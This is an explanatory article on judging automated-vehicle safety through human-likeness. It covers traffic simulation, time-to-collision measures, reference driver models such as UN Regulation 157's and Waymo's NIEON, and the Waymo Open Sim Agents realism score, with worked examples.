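# Human-likeness as a measure of interaction safety: realism scores, driving Turing tests and predictability studies

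## What is being measured, and why it might say something about safety

In the evaluation of automated vehicles, human-likeness is how closely a vehicle, or a simulated road user in the same test, behaves like people in traffic. Developers compute scores that compare simulated movement with recorded movement, and they check whether simulated traffic crashes as often as real traffic. They also run driving Turing tests, in which people judge whether a human or a machine is driving, and record how accurately people anticipate a vehicle's next move. Many developers treat a good result as evidence that the vehicle will interact safely with other road users. That inference combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

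### A left turn in San Francisco

On 3 June 2022 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the automated-vehicle unit of General Motors, began an unprotected left turn in San Francisco, crossing oncoming traffic with no signal to hold that traffic back. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph in a bus and right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. Cruise's driving software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other driver went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries. The police put most of the fault on the other driver, and Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Cruise still recalled the software in 80 vehicles, and stated that its newer version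 would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

That last statement depends on what the other driver would have done if the Cruise car had moved differently, and simulation exists largely to answer such questions.

A simulator starts from a log, a recording of real traffic that stores the positions of all road users over time. In the logs that the automated-driving company Waymo has released for research, a scene lasts about nine seconds and has ten positions per second for each road user. The simulator takes the first moments of a scene and computes a continuation, called a rollout. Because traffic could have continued in many ways, engineers usually compute many rollouts of one scene.

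The simplest way to fill a rollout with traffic is log replay, in which everyone except the vehicle under test repeats their recorded movements and cannot react to anything new. In the San Francisco scene, the replayed car would come through at 40 mph even if the new software had left its vehicle standing in full view in that lane. A real driver might have braked. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, warn that replay heavily overstates how aggressive real road users are, because replayed cars never give way. They consider cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a fixed formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead, too accommodating. Replay can therefore make a sound driving system look dangerous, and IDM traffic can hide the faults of a poor one.

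Log replay is an open-loop method because road users follow a fixed path whatever happens around them. In a closed-loop simulation, each road user observes the scene again at every step and responds to what the others have just done. These simulated road users (cars, cyclists and pedestrians) are called sim agents. Montali and colleagues created the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a public benchmark that ranks sim agents by a realism score.

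### Human-like traffic and human-like vehicles

A simulated oncoming driver should behave like a person so that the test is valid. On some accounts, the vehicle under test should too, so that the people around it can cope with it. Developers sometimes use the same score for both aims, although they are different.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse writes mainly about the vehicle. She calls a driving policy (a rule that turns what the vehicle observes into what it does next) human-like if it "blends in", meaning that its behaviour is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. Her working assumption is that such a policy will coordinate better with people outside the simulator. In a footnote, she distinguishes this from the other use of human-likeness, where the goal is traffic that acts like people and responds meaningfully to the policy under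 test.

The driver in the bus lane shows why a high score for similarity to people can be good for simulated traffic but bad for a driving system. Simulated traffic without such drivers makes the test too easy, because real streets have them. But a driving system that comes down a bus lane at 40 mph has a fault, however many people do the same. A vehicle that never speeds or misjudges a gap differs from human drivers in a way that nobody should want to correct, yet a simulator full of such vehicles would represent a city's traffic poorly.

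### Interaction safety and its measures

Interaction safety is how rarely and how mildly a driving system's encounters with other road users end in a conflict or crash. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) treats two road users as interacting when their behaviour appears to be influenced by the possibility that both are heading for the same space at the same time. A traffic conflict is narrower, because the 1977 definition the paper quotes requires two road users to be so close in space and time that a collision is imminent unless one of them changes course. A driver who waits for a gap before turning left is interacting with the oncoming traffic but is not in conflict with it.

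The most direct measure of safety is the crash rate, which is the number of crashes per mile on the road or the share of simulated episodes that contain a collision. A vehicle can avoid crashes by never moving, as Montali and colleagues point out for simulated road users, so evaluators also check that the vehicle gets where it is going. But waiting is not a failure in itself. A British proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have the guidance on draft United Nations rules treat waiting at an unprotected turn as normal interaction with traffic.

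The other qualification concerns blame. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) counts all collisions and, separately, those the evaluated vehicle caused, because a replayed car can hit that vehicle from behind when it has done nothing wrong. The distinction is fair, but counting only at-fault collisions can discard information. An at-fault count based on the police report would probably have left out the San Francisco crash, yet Cruise still found something to improve in its software.

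Crashes also differ in severity, which evaluators express through impact speed or injury. Regulators care about both frequency and severity. In June 2026, the United Nations vehicle-regulation forum adopted common rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required that the system's driving not cause a collision and that the system aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft set no quantitative limits, so anyone judging a particular system still has to choose them.

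Crashes are rare, so a fleet must drive a very long way before its crash rate means much. Researchers fill the gap with near-crashes and use surrogate measures to find them. The commonest is time to collision (TTC), the time left before impact if both parties carry on as they are. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), on automatic emergency braking, defines it as distance divided by relative speed. For a car behind another in the same lane:

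TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂), provided that v₁ > v₂

Here d is the gap, v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car ahead. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one travelling at 10, has a TTC of 4 seconds. Evaluators usually take the lowest value in an encounter and compare it with a threshold. *AgentDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving scenarios, labels values as unsafe at 0.5 seconds and as near misses at 1 second.

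For crossing paths, *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) divides the later-arriving vehicle's distance from the conflict point, where the paths meet, by its speed. Suppose an oncoming car is 36 metres from that point. It would arrive in 3.2 seconds at 25 mph and 2.0 seconds at 40 mph. If the car were travelling at 40 mph, a planner that assumed it was keeping to a 25 mph limit would overestimate the available time by more than a second.

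TTC gives no value when one car follows another at a distance of one metre and exactly the same speed, though few people would call that safe. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at intersections, describes two measures commonly used alongside TTC. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving the conflict point and another arriving there. It is calculated from what actually happened, so it doesn't assume constant speed. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash is the gentlest braking that would prevent contact. When the car ahead holds its speed, this rate is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. In the example above, it is about 0.6 metres per second squared, which is light braking.

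### Matching a distribution

A simulated driver's average distance from a single recorded trajectory is a misleading measure of whether it moves like a person, because people act differently in the same situation. Suppose that of a hundred drivers who meet the same gap at the same intersection, seventy wait and thirty go. The log of any one encounter contains only one of these outcomes. A simulator that goes in three rollouts out of ten matches the population exactly, but the distance measure still penalises it whenever its choice differs from the recorded driver's. A model that minimises the average squared distance does worse at reproducing human behaviour, because it compromises between the two options and creeps halfway into the intersection, which none of the hundred drivers did.

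Montali and colleagues therefore define realism as matching the whole distribution of human behaviour. In principle, the evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability the simulator gave to what the recorded driver did, and averages it over many scenes. In the example, a simulator that goes 30% of the time scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.61 per scene. One that goes only 1% of the time scores about −1.39. Higher scores are better, and a rate of 30% gives the highest possible score.

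The same arithmetic applies to bad driving. If one driver in a hundred turns into a gap that is far too short, the best-scoring simulator also does so in one rollout in a hundred. This is the right behavior for simulated traffic but a defect in a vehicle that carries passengers.

### Imitation learning and self-play

How closely a driving policy resembles people depends largely on how its developers trained it. In imitation learning, they record what people do in various situations and train the policy to act similarly, so they don't have to define good driving. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that this training minimises error in situations the expert visited, but small errors on the road carry the policy into situations the expert never showed. A car that takes a left turn slightly too wide sees a scene slightly unlike any in the log, responds slightly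 worse, and drifts further. A policy can therefore look very human at each step and still drive badly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in a closed loop, where each action affects the next situation.

Self-play uses no human examples. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward, with copies of the same policy controlling the other road users. The reward can be as simple as plus one for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or for leaving the road. These policies can become very good at avoiding one another. However, Cornelisse and colleagues warn that they may arrive at conventions that are effective but "alien", such as driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, if they are given only a destination and a penalty for crashing. At an unprotected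 left turn, the copies might all learn to yield to whoever is turning, which would work perfectly among themselves but fail with the first human who expects right of way. The two methods can be combined, using a little human data to pull self-play towards familiar behaviour.

### The claims that link human-likeness to safety

Four claims do most of the work, and they need different evidence.

The claim is that realistic traffic makes test results valid. If simulated road users do what people do, as often as people do it, then the share of rollouts that end in a crash estimates the share on the road. But Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that recordings do not settle how people would have responded if the automated vehicle had behaved differently. Models trained on recordings may look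 right while the vehicle follows its recorded path, but once it departs from that path, they may yield when they should not or fail to brake. Tests of new software are meant to cover these departures. Even if the claim holds, it would not show that the vehicle is safe, since a valid test can show that a vehicle is dangerous.

Familiar behaviour also seems easier to predict, and Markkula and colleagues note that automated vehicles may cause crashes if they act in ways that people do not expect. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which proposes changes to a safety standard for vehicle electronics, uses closeness to the distribution of human trajectories as a measure of predictability. This measure is open to doubt because predictability depends on what observers expect, which a comparison of trajectories does not test. A tram moves like no human motorist, yet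 everyone can tell where it will go next. Drivers who change lanes without signalling surprise people even though their behaviour is well within the human distribution.

Another argument for human-likeness is that ordinary drivers are competent. Kaths (2022), in *Cyclists' interactions with other road users from a safety perspective*, describes traffic researcher Christer Hydén's safety pyramid, which has harmless encounters at its broad base, fewer conflicts above them, and crashes at the narrow top. A system that copies typical behaviour would mostly copy the harmless encounters. This argument is reasonable for typical seconds of driving, but safety depends heavily on untypical ones, and a score averaged over all seconds may barely reflect them. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the draft United Nations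 rules require at least the level of a "competent and careful human driver", which is a higher standard than the average driver.

Human-likeness may also affect safety through acceptance. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) argues that vehicles that copy human courtesies are easier to understand, which improves both road safety and acceptance. People may well prefer a car that feels human, but that preference affects safety only indirectly and could either improve or reduce it. Rahmani and colleagues describe how a driver who has seen an automated vehicle stop abruptly may stay far back, while one who has watched it drive smoothly may follow it closely. Trust can therefore shorten the gaps that prevent rear-end crashes.

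One objection to all this is that copying people also copies their mistakes. A system trained or scored on human data may reproduce speeding and misjudged gaps along with the courtesy. Such a copied mistake or violation is an imported error. Developers can remove the bad driving from the data, but *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models of traffic, observes that demonstrations without mistakes contain no corrections either. A developer who deletes every badly judged left turn from the logs also deletes the braking and steering that drivers used to recover.

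## Choosing which human drivers to compare with

An evaluator has to decide which humans to compare a vehicle with before judging whether it drives like a human. Speeding down a bus lane, as the driver in San Francisco did, is human-like by the standard of all the city's traffic but not by that of its careful drivers. The standard an evaluator chooses, called the human reference, can be a group of drivers, a set of recordings or a mathematical model of a driver.

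### The candidates

The easiest comparison group is every driver in the log. This requires no judgement about who drives well, but it includes people who are speeding, drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2022) note in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that this makes it difficult to base a safety standard on such data. Correcting for the bad behaviour is also difficult. They cite research in which drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting, so not using a phone reduced crash risk by less than a comparison with ideal driving would suggest.

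An evaluator can also restrict the reference to one region or driving style. Engström and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, expect American and French drivers to respond differently to the same conflict because they have learned to expect different behavior from other road users. The reference can also be narrowed unintentionally if the drivers in a dataset don't represent the wider population. The largest public collection of everyday driving, the Strategic Highway Research Program 2 (SHRP2), recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers. About half of them were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States.

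A stricter reference is a driver who is sober, awake and watching the road. Waymo's version never looks away from the danger, which no real driver can match because everyone sometimes glances at a mirror or a control. Regulators have preferred the phrase "competent and careful". The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as handling the vehicle well in critical situations. According to AI for Good's *A driving license for autonomous vehicles*, an industry group proposed a "Turing Test for the road" in 2019 that a vehicle would pass by matching or exceeding a competent and careful driver, whether or not anyone could tell it from a person.

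Olleja (2026) explains in the doctoral thesis *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* that a reference model of one driver gives a system a pass or a fail, while a reference model of a population, from cautious to aggressive drivers, can estimate how many crashes and injuries the system would prevent.

### The driver model in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving within a motorway lane. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record of the UN (2020). The regulation requires the system to minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex offers two mathematical models of such a driver for three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. Mattas and colleagues (2022)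 explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the models separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. The system must avoid the preventable ones.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) set out the parameters in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. In a cut-in, the first model ignores a neighbouring car that stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its own lane, because drivers normally wander that much. Once the car goes further, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake. It then brakes as soon as the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Its deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity, and stays there. The model never steers. The regulation does not explain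 these values, although a document from the Japanese car industry gives some background.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, has no fixed delay. It uses the other car's sideways and forward motion to predict whether the two paths will meet, then computes two numbers between 0 and 1. The first indicates that the driver should be more defensive, and the second that a crash is imminent. While the second number is zero, the model brakes in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 metres per second squared. When the second rises above zero, braking can reach 6 metres per second squared.

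### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its reference model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It differs from the first UN model mainly in that its response time depends on how quickly the danger develops. People brake sooner when a car ahead stops hard than when it slows gently, so a single reaction time is too slow for some conflicts and too fast for others. It is also often unclear when to start measuring reaction time. For example, a driver on a main road may watch a car approach from a side street for several seconds before it is apparent that the car will not give way.

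Engström and colleagues use surprise to solve both problems. A driver starts with an expectation, such as that the car in the next lane will stay there. The clock starts at the first visible sign that the expectation is wrong. A second mark comes when the evidence is clear. In a cut-in, these are the moments when the other car starts moving sideways and when it starts to cross the lane line. The time between them is the ramp-up time, and the model's response time, in seconds, is:

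response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger appears all at once, but 1.57 seconds after the first sign if the danger takes two seconds to become clear.

The researchers fitted this line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, after removing drivers who were drowsy or had looked away. People marked the start and end of the surprise by hand, using a measurement of how fast the car ahead grew in the video image as a guide. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, which leaves much of the variation between drivers unexplained. The researchers also predicted the average response times in four driving-simulator experiments. The measured averages ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and the predicted averages from 0.94 to 2.36 seconds. The predictions explained 62% of the variance, though four averages are a small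 test. In the experiment with the slowest responses, the predicted braking came 0.8 seconds too early.

The same paper demonstrates a version that needs no hand-marking. A learned model of traffic predicts where the other car will be one second later, as a probability distribution. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the position the car actually reached. This is the quantity from the realism calculation earlier, with its sign reversed. The surprise then accumulates:

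dA/dt = k·s(t) + λ·A(t) + v(t)

Here A is the accumulated evidence, s is the surprise, k sets how strongly surprise counts, λ is a leakage term and v is random noise. The driver acts when A reaches a threshold. A lower threshold gives faster responses but more false alarms.

Once NIEON responds, its deceleration grows by 30 metres per second squared each second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, so it reaches full braking in about 0.28 seconds. Scanlon and colleagues derived these values from human crashes and near-crashes. They simulate braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right. Waymo's test method uses the best of the three outcomes, which gives NIEON an advantage over real drivers, who must choose without knowing how each option will end.

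*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses the model. The company groups scenarios by type of conflict and, in each group, requires its vehicle to do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and events likely to cause serious injury. It makes the test stricter or looser by changing the constant in the response-time formula, which is roughly like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. The constant is lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the vehicle has to match or beat a quicker driver in those scenarios.

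Scanlon and colleagues applied NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, to simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 conflicts that called for emergency action, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system reduced serious-injury risk by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. This suggests that an attentive driver is a demanding standard, although the sample is small and Waymo built the system, NIEON and the simulator.

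NIEON also begins each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's system had chosen. The researchers did this to isolate emergency response, but if the system approached too fast, NIEON would start too fast as well. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a careful person would have avoided the conflict altogether.

### Testing the reference drivers against real ones

Olleja and colleagues tested both UN models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which a slower car had cut in abruptly. They reconstructed each event from video and removed the real driver's braking, so that the car continued at constant speed. They then had each model take over at the point where it triggered braking. The real drivers had avoided a crash in all 38 events, but 24 would have ended in a crash without any braking.

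The first UN model crashed in three of the events, all involving a car moving sideways quickly. The model responds only to the other car's position, after a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds, so it reacts no faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. It braked in 34 of the events, later than the real driver in 27 of those, with a median delay of half a second. About 63% of the real drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the model did so in only 35% of its events.

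Using near-crashes probably favours the human drivers over any model only slightly. By definition, these drivers all avoided a collision, but only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The researchers also excluded drivers whom the database recorded as distracted, which makes the sample somewhat safer. On the other hand, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the selection favoured events that required hard braking. Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers, or even to worse ones, than to careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore have braked earlier than these people did.

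The Fuzzy Safety Model braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events and had no crashes, partly because its braking is overcautious. Its median lead was 0.7 seconds, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja reports that Mattas and colleagues saw a similar tendency in ordinary German motorway traffic, where the model often reacted to cars that were not changing lanes.

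These failures also occur outside regulation. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model of the kind that planners use to predict other drivers. After being trained on each of 3,279 human lane changes and put in the same conditions, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. A model fitted to human driving data will not necessarily drive like the people it was fitted to.

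A response time measured in one kind of conflict may not apply to another. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern in which drivers see the threat, wait and then respond, depending on the time left, their uncertainty and what the surroundings allow. The review *Knowing When to Move* (2026) favours models that accumulate evidence over fixed reaction times, and notes that industry already uses such models. These models still need testing in each type of conflict where an evaluator relies on them.

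### A car cuts in ahead

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph). A car 22 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at a steady 15 metres per second, starts to move into the vehicle's lane. The car's side is 0.85 metres from the lane line and it drifts at 0.85 metres per second, so it reaches the line after one second. The automated vehicle is closing at 10 metres per second and, unless it brakes, will hit the car 2.2 seconds after the car starts to move across.

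Give every driver the brakes of the first UN model, which build up to a deceleration *a* of 7.6 metres per second squared over a time *τ* of 0.6 seconds. If Δv is the closing speed and *t* the time before braking starts, the gap a driver needs is:

gap = Δv·t + Δv·τ/2 + Δv²/(2a) − a·τ²/24

The first term is the distance lost before braking. The other terms add up to about 9.5 metres, the distance lost while the brakes remove the speed difference. Each extra tenth of a second before braking therefore adds one metre to the total distance lost.

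An attentive driver has a ramp-up time of one second, so Waymo's formula gives a response time of 1.10 seconds. The formula's coefficients come from rear-end conflicts and serve here only as an illustration. The average driver in this example takes 1.5 seconds. A distracted driver looks at a phone for the first 1.5 seconds, looks up when the car is already over the line, and brakes 0.63 seconds later. In the UN model, the driver notices the car after 0.44 seconds, when it has drifted 0.375 metres, and brakes 1.15 seconds after that.

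The automated vehicle brakes after 1.30 seconds. It needs 22.5 metres, half a metre more than it has, and hits the other car at a relative speed of 2.7 metres per second. The vehicle fails if the reference driver would have avoided the crash. Otherwise, the evaluator calls the crash unpreventable and the vehicle passes.

| Reference driver | Starts braking after | Gap needed | Result with 22 metres | Verdict on the vehicle |
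|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.10 s | 20.5 m | No crash | Fail |
| Average | 1.50 s | 24.5 m | Crash at 6.1 m/s | Pass |
| First UN model | 1.59 s | 25.4 m | Crash at 7.2 m/s | Pass |
| Distracted | 2.13 s | 30.8 m | Crash at 10 m/s | Pass |

The vehicle did the same thing in every row. Comparing it with the UN model, which is supposed to represent a careful driver, leads to the same conclusion as comparing it with the distracted driver.

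Response time is only part of careful driving. If the vehicle had been travelling one metre per second slower when the other car began to move, it would have needed 19.6 metres and avoided the crash, even with its response time of 1.30 seconds. A careful person might have slowed down after seeing a slow car in the next lane. A comparison with NIEON would not show the benefit of slowing down early, because NIEON would start at the vehicle's own speed.

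### Which reference to use

Simulated traffic should normally be compared with the full population of human drivers, including speeders and distracted drivers, rather than with an average driver. In the cut-in above, a simulator in which every driver took 1.5 seconds to react would produce a crash every time, whereas real drivers would sometimes brake soon enough.

The main objection is that recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes and may come from unrepresentative volunteers. A simulator can match them well and still get the rate of serious errors wrong, so evaluators have to calibrate that rate separately. Some tests don't need the full population. Kusano and colleagues do not weight their scenarios by how often they occur, because they want to know how the vehicle handles a dangerous manoeuvre. An evaluator estimating a crash rate would need to weight them.

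It is better to compare the vehicle with a careful, attentive driver than with all drivers, because the broader comparison would excuse crashes that a sober person watching the road would have avoided. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* warns that excessive care makes a vehicle too conservative to be useful. Evaluators can address this by also checking for needless braking and slow progress.

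An overcautious reference model can also set a standard that even careful people might not meet. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane and, a second or two later, cuts in suddenly. A model that brakes at the first drift avoids the crash, so the evaluator calls the crash preventable, although even a careful person might have ignored the drift and then been unable to stop in time. Regulators may still want machines to exceed human ability, but they should then defend that standard on its own merits and not present it as what a careful driver would do. Even if a system outperforms a careful driver in selected conflicts, evaluators need to compare crash rates to show that a fleet reduces harm overall.

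The evaluator should set the response time, braking and starting speed of any reference driver before seeing the vehicle's results. In the cut-in, the vehicle would pass instead of fail if the attentive driver responded 0.2 seconds later.

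## Scoring simulated road users against recorded driving

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) compares simulated traffic with everyone Waymo's cars recorded, whether or not they were careful. Its score, the realism meta-metric, measures how probable a simulator made what the recorded road users did next.

### The task

For each test scene, the entrant receives a map, the traffic signal states and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement (eleven positions per road user). Montali and colleagues ask for 32 different 8-second continuations, in steps of a tenth of a second. A scene has up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, including the automated vehicle that made the recording. The test set has 44,920 scenes, and Waymo keeps the rest of each recording secret.

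Entrants run their own simulators and upload only the position and heading of a box for each road user at each step. The rules don't require the boxes to move as real cars can. No new road users enter the scene, and the boxes keep their size. *ECoSim* (2026), a paper on controllable traffic simulation, explains that entrants must simulate every road user present at the start, but the score is an average over only certain target road users.

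### Separating the vehicle from the traffic

Developers want simulated traffic in order to test new driving software, so the traffic model must not depend on the software that drives the vehicle. WOSAC therefore requires two separate models:

p(vehicle, traffic | c) = ∏ₜ π(vehicleₜ | past, c) · q(trafficₜ | past, c)

Here c is the map and the recorded opening, and "past" is every position up to the previous step. The model π picks the vehicle's next position, and q picks the next positions of everyone else. Neither model has access to the other's choice for that step. Waymo's current rules page, *Sim Agents*, explains that a developer could in principle replace π with a new release of the driving software and keep q. The developer could not do this with a single model that planned all 8 seconds for everyone. In such a model, an oncoming driver could slow down for a left turn that the vehicle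 had not yet started, and would still slow down if the new software waited instead of turning.

Waymo cannot tell from uploaded trajectories whether an entrant obeyed this rule, so its staff have to read the entrants' reports and code. In 2023, MTR+++ had the second-highest score of any team's entry, although it updated its plans only once every two seconds and did not separate the vehicle from the traffic. The 2024 edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* lets a model observe the scene as rarely as once a second and fill in the steps between, so a simulated driver can take up to a second to detect that the car ahead is braking.

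The challenge also never makes the swap that the rule is meant to allow. Entrants control the vehicle themselves, and the evaluation scores it like any other road user. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) did hand the vehicle to outside planners, using a different dataset, nuPlan. Its simulated road users were off the road 5.9% of the time when the simulator drove everyone, and about 13% of the time when an outside planner drove the vehicle. The vehicle collided with simulated traffic at a rate of 10.5% with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one. Scoring a simulator while it drives everyone may therefore overstate how well it will perform for developers, who will use it with a vehicle it does not control.

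### From 32 rollouts to one number

WOSAC reduces each future to a few features and estimates their probabilities by counting. Ideally, the evaluator would use the probability each simulator assigns to the entire recorded future. But that future can contain more than 40,000 numbers (128 road users, 80 steps, three coordinates and a heading), and many simulators can produce samples but can't compute the probability of a particular outcome.

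The features fall into three groups:

- Kinematic features describe a road user's own motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed (how fast the heading changes) and angular acceleration.
- Interactive features are the distance to the nearest other road user, the time to collision, and whether the road user collides with anything.
- Map features are the distance to the road edge, whether the road user leaves the road and, since 2025, whether a vehicle runs a red light.

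A negative distance to another road user means that the two boxes overlap, and it counts as a collision. The 2023 definition of time to collision applies only to a road user who is following another. Speed has no sign, so a car reversing at 5 metres per second has the same speed value as one driving forwards at that rate. Montali and colleagues accept this because people rarely reverse, but a self-play policy that had learned to drive backwards would not score lower on this feature for doing so.

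For each road user and each numerical feature, the evaluator sorts the values from all 32 rollouts and all 80 steps into a histogram. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the number of bins as 20. If nₖ of the values fall in bin k, the estimated probability of that bin is:

p(k) = (nₖ + 0.1) / (n + 0.1 × 20)

Here n is the total number of values, normally 32 × 80 = 2,560. The added 0.1 stops an empty bin from having a probability of zero, whose logarithm would be minus infinity. The evaluator then looks up the bin kₜ into which the recorded road user fell at each step t, and averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

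m = exp[ (1/V) · Σₜ ln p(kₜ) ]

The sum runs over the V steps at which the recording has valid data. The result, m, is the geometric mean of the probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no features work the same way but with two bins. For the collision feature, the answer for a rollout is yes if a collision occurs at any point in it.

Because the histogram mixes all the time steps, a simulated driver who brakes at the third second matches a recorded driver who brakes at the fourth. Montali and colleagues chose this deliberately so that entrants would not have to reproduce the exact timing of what people did. Ignoring the order of events has drawbacks, though. Mixing the time steps also means that a perfect copy of the log does not score 1, as the example below shows.

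Finally, the evaluator takes a weighted sum of the features and averages it over N scenes:

M = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ · mᵢⱼ, where the weights wⱼ add up to 1

Montali and colleagues and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) both print the formula with an extra division by the number of features. With nine features and weights that add up to 1, no simulator could score above 0.11 under that formula. The published scores are higher, so they cannot have been computed with it.

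The average over road users is also easy to get wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues give a formula that takes the geometric mean over road users and time steps together. Cornelisse describes converting to ordinary probabilities first and then averaging. For two cars with collision likelihoods of 0.94 and 0.06, the geometric mean is 0.24 and the ordinary average is 0.50. Using Waymo's published evaluation code is safer than relying on anyone's description.

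### A worked example

Consider one car driving along a city street. The bins here are 1.25 metres per second wide, a choice made for the illustration. Its 2,560 simulated speeds and 80 recorded speeds fall as follows:

| Speed (m/s) | Simulated values | Share of simulated values | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00–6.25 | 256 | 10% | 0 |
| 6.25–7.50 | 640 | 25% | 20 |
| 7.50–8.75 | 1,280 | 50% | 40 |
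| 8.75–10.00 | 384 | 15% | 20 |

The small correction for empty bins hardly changes these shares. The recorded car spent half its time in a bin with probability 0.50, a quarter in one with 0.25 and a quarter in one with 0.15, so its speed likelihood is:

m = exp(0.5 ln 0.50 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.15) ≈ 0.31

A simulator that copied the recorded trajectory 32 times would put 25%, 50% and 25% of its values in the three occupied bins and score 0.35. No simulator could score higher for this car, because the recorded speeds fall in three bins and a histogram can't give all three a high probability.

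Recorded values outside the simulated range lower the likelihood sharply. If the recorded car had spent just one of its 40 middle steps at a speed that occurred in no rollout, the likelihood would have dropped from 0.31 to 0.28. This encourages entrants to submit varied rollouts.

Now suppose the car collides in 2 of the 32 rollouts. The estimated probability of a collision is 2/32, or about 0.06. If the log contains no collision, the collision likelihood is 30/32, or about 0.94. If the log shows the car colliding, perhaps because of an error in the recorded positions, the likelihood is about 0.06.

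*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights of the 2025 version. The table applies them to the car, with invented but typical values for the other features. The car leaves the road in one rollout and never runs a red light.

| Feature | Weight | Likelihood | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.016 |
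| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Angular speed | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| Angular acceleration | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.033 |
| Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.234 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.034 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.242 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.777 |

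If the log had marked the car as colliding, the total would have been 0.558. With no collision in the log, eliminating the two simulated collisions would add 0.016 to the total, while matching the recorded speeds perfectly would add only 0.002. A car's moment-to-moment motion affects its score much less than whether it hits something or leaves the road.

Pei and colleagues publish all ten feature likelihoods for their own model. Their weighted sum, using the same weights, is 0.7858, which exactly matches the model's official score.

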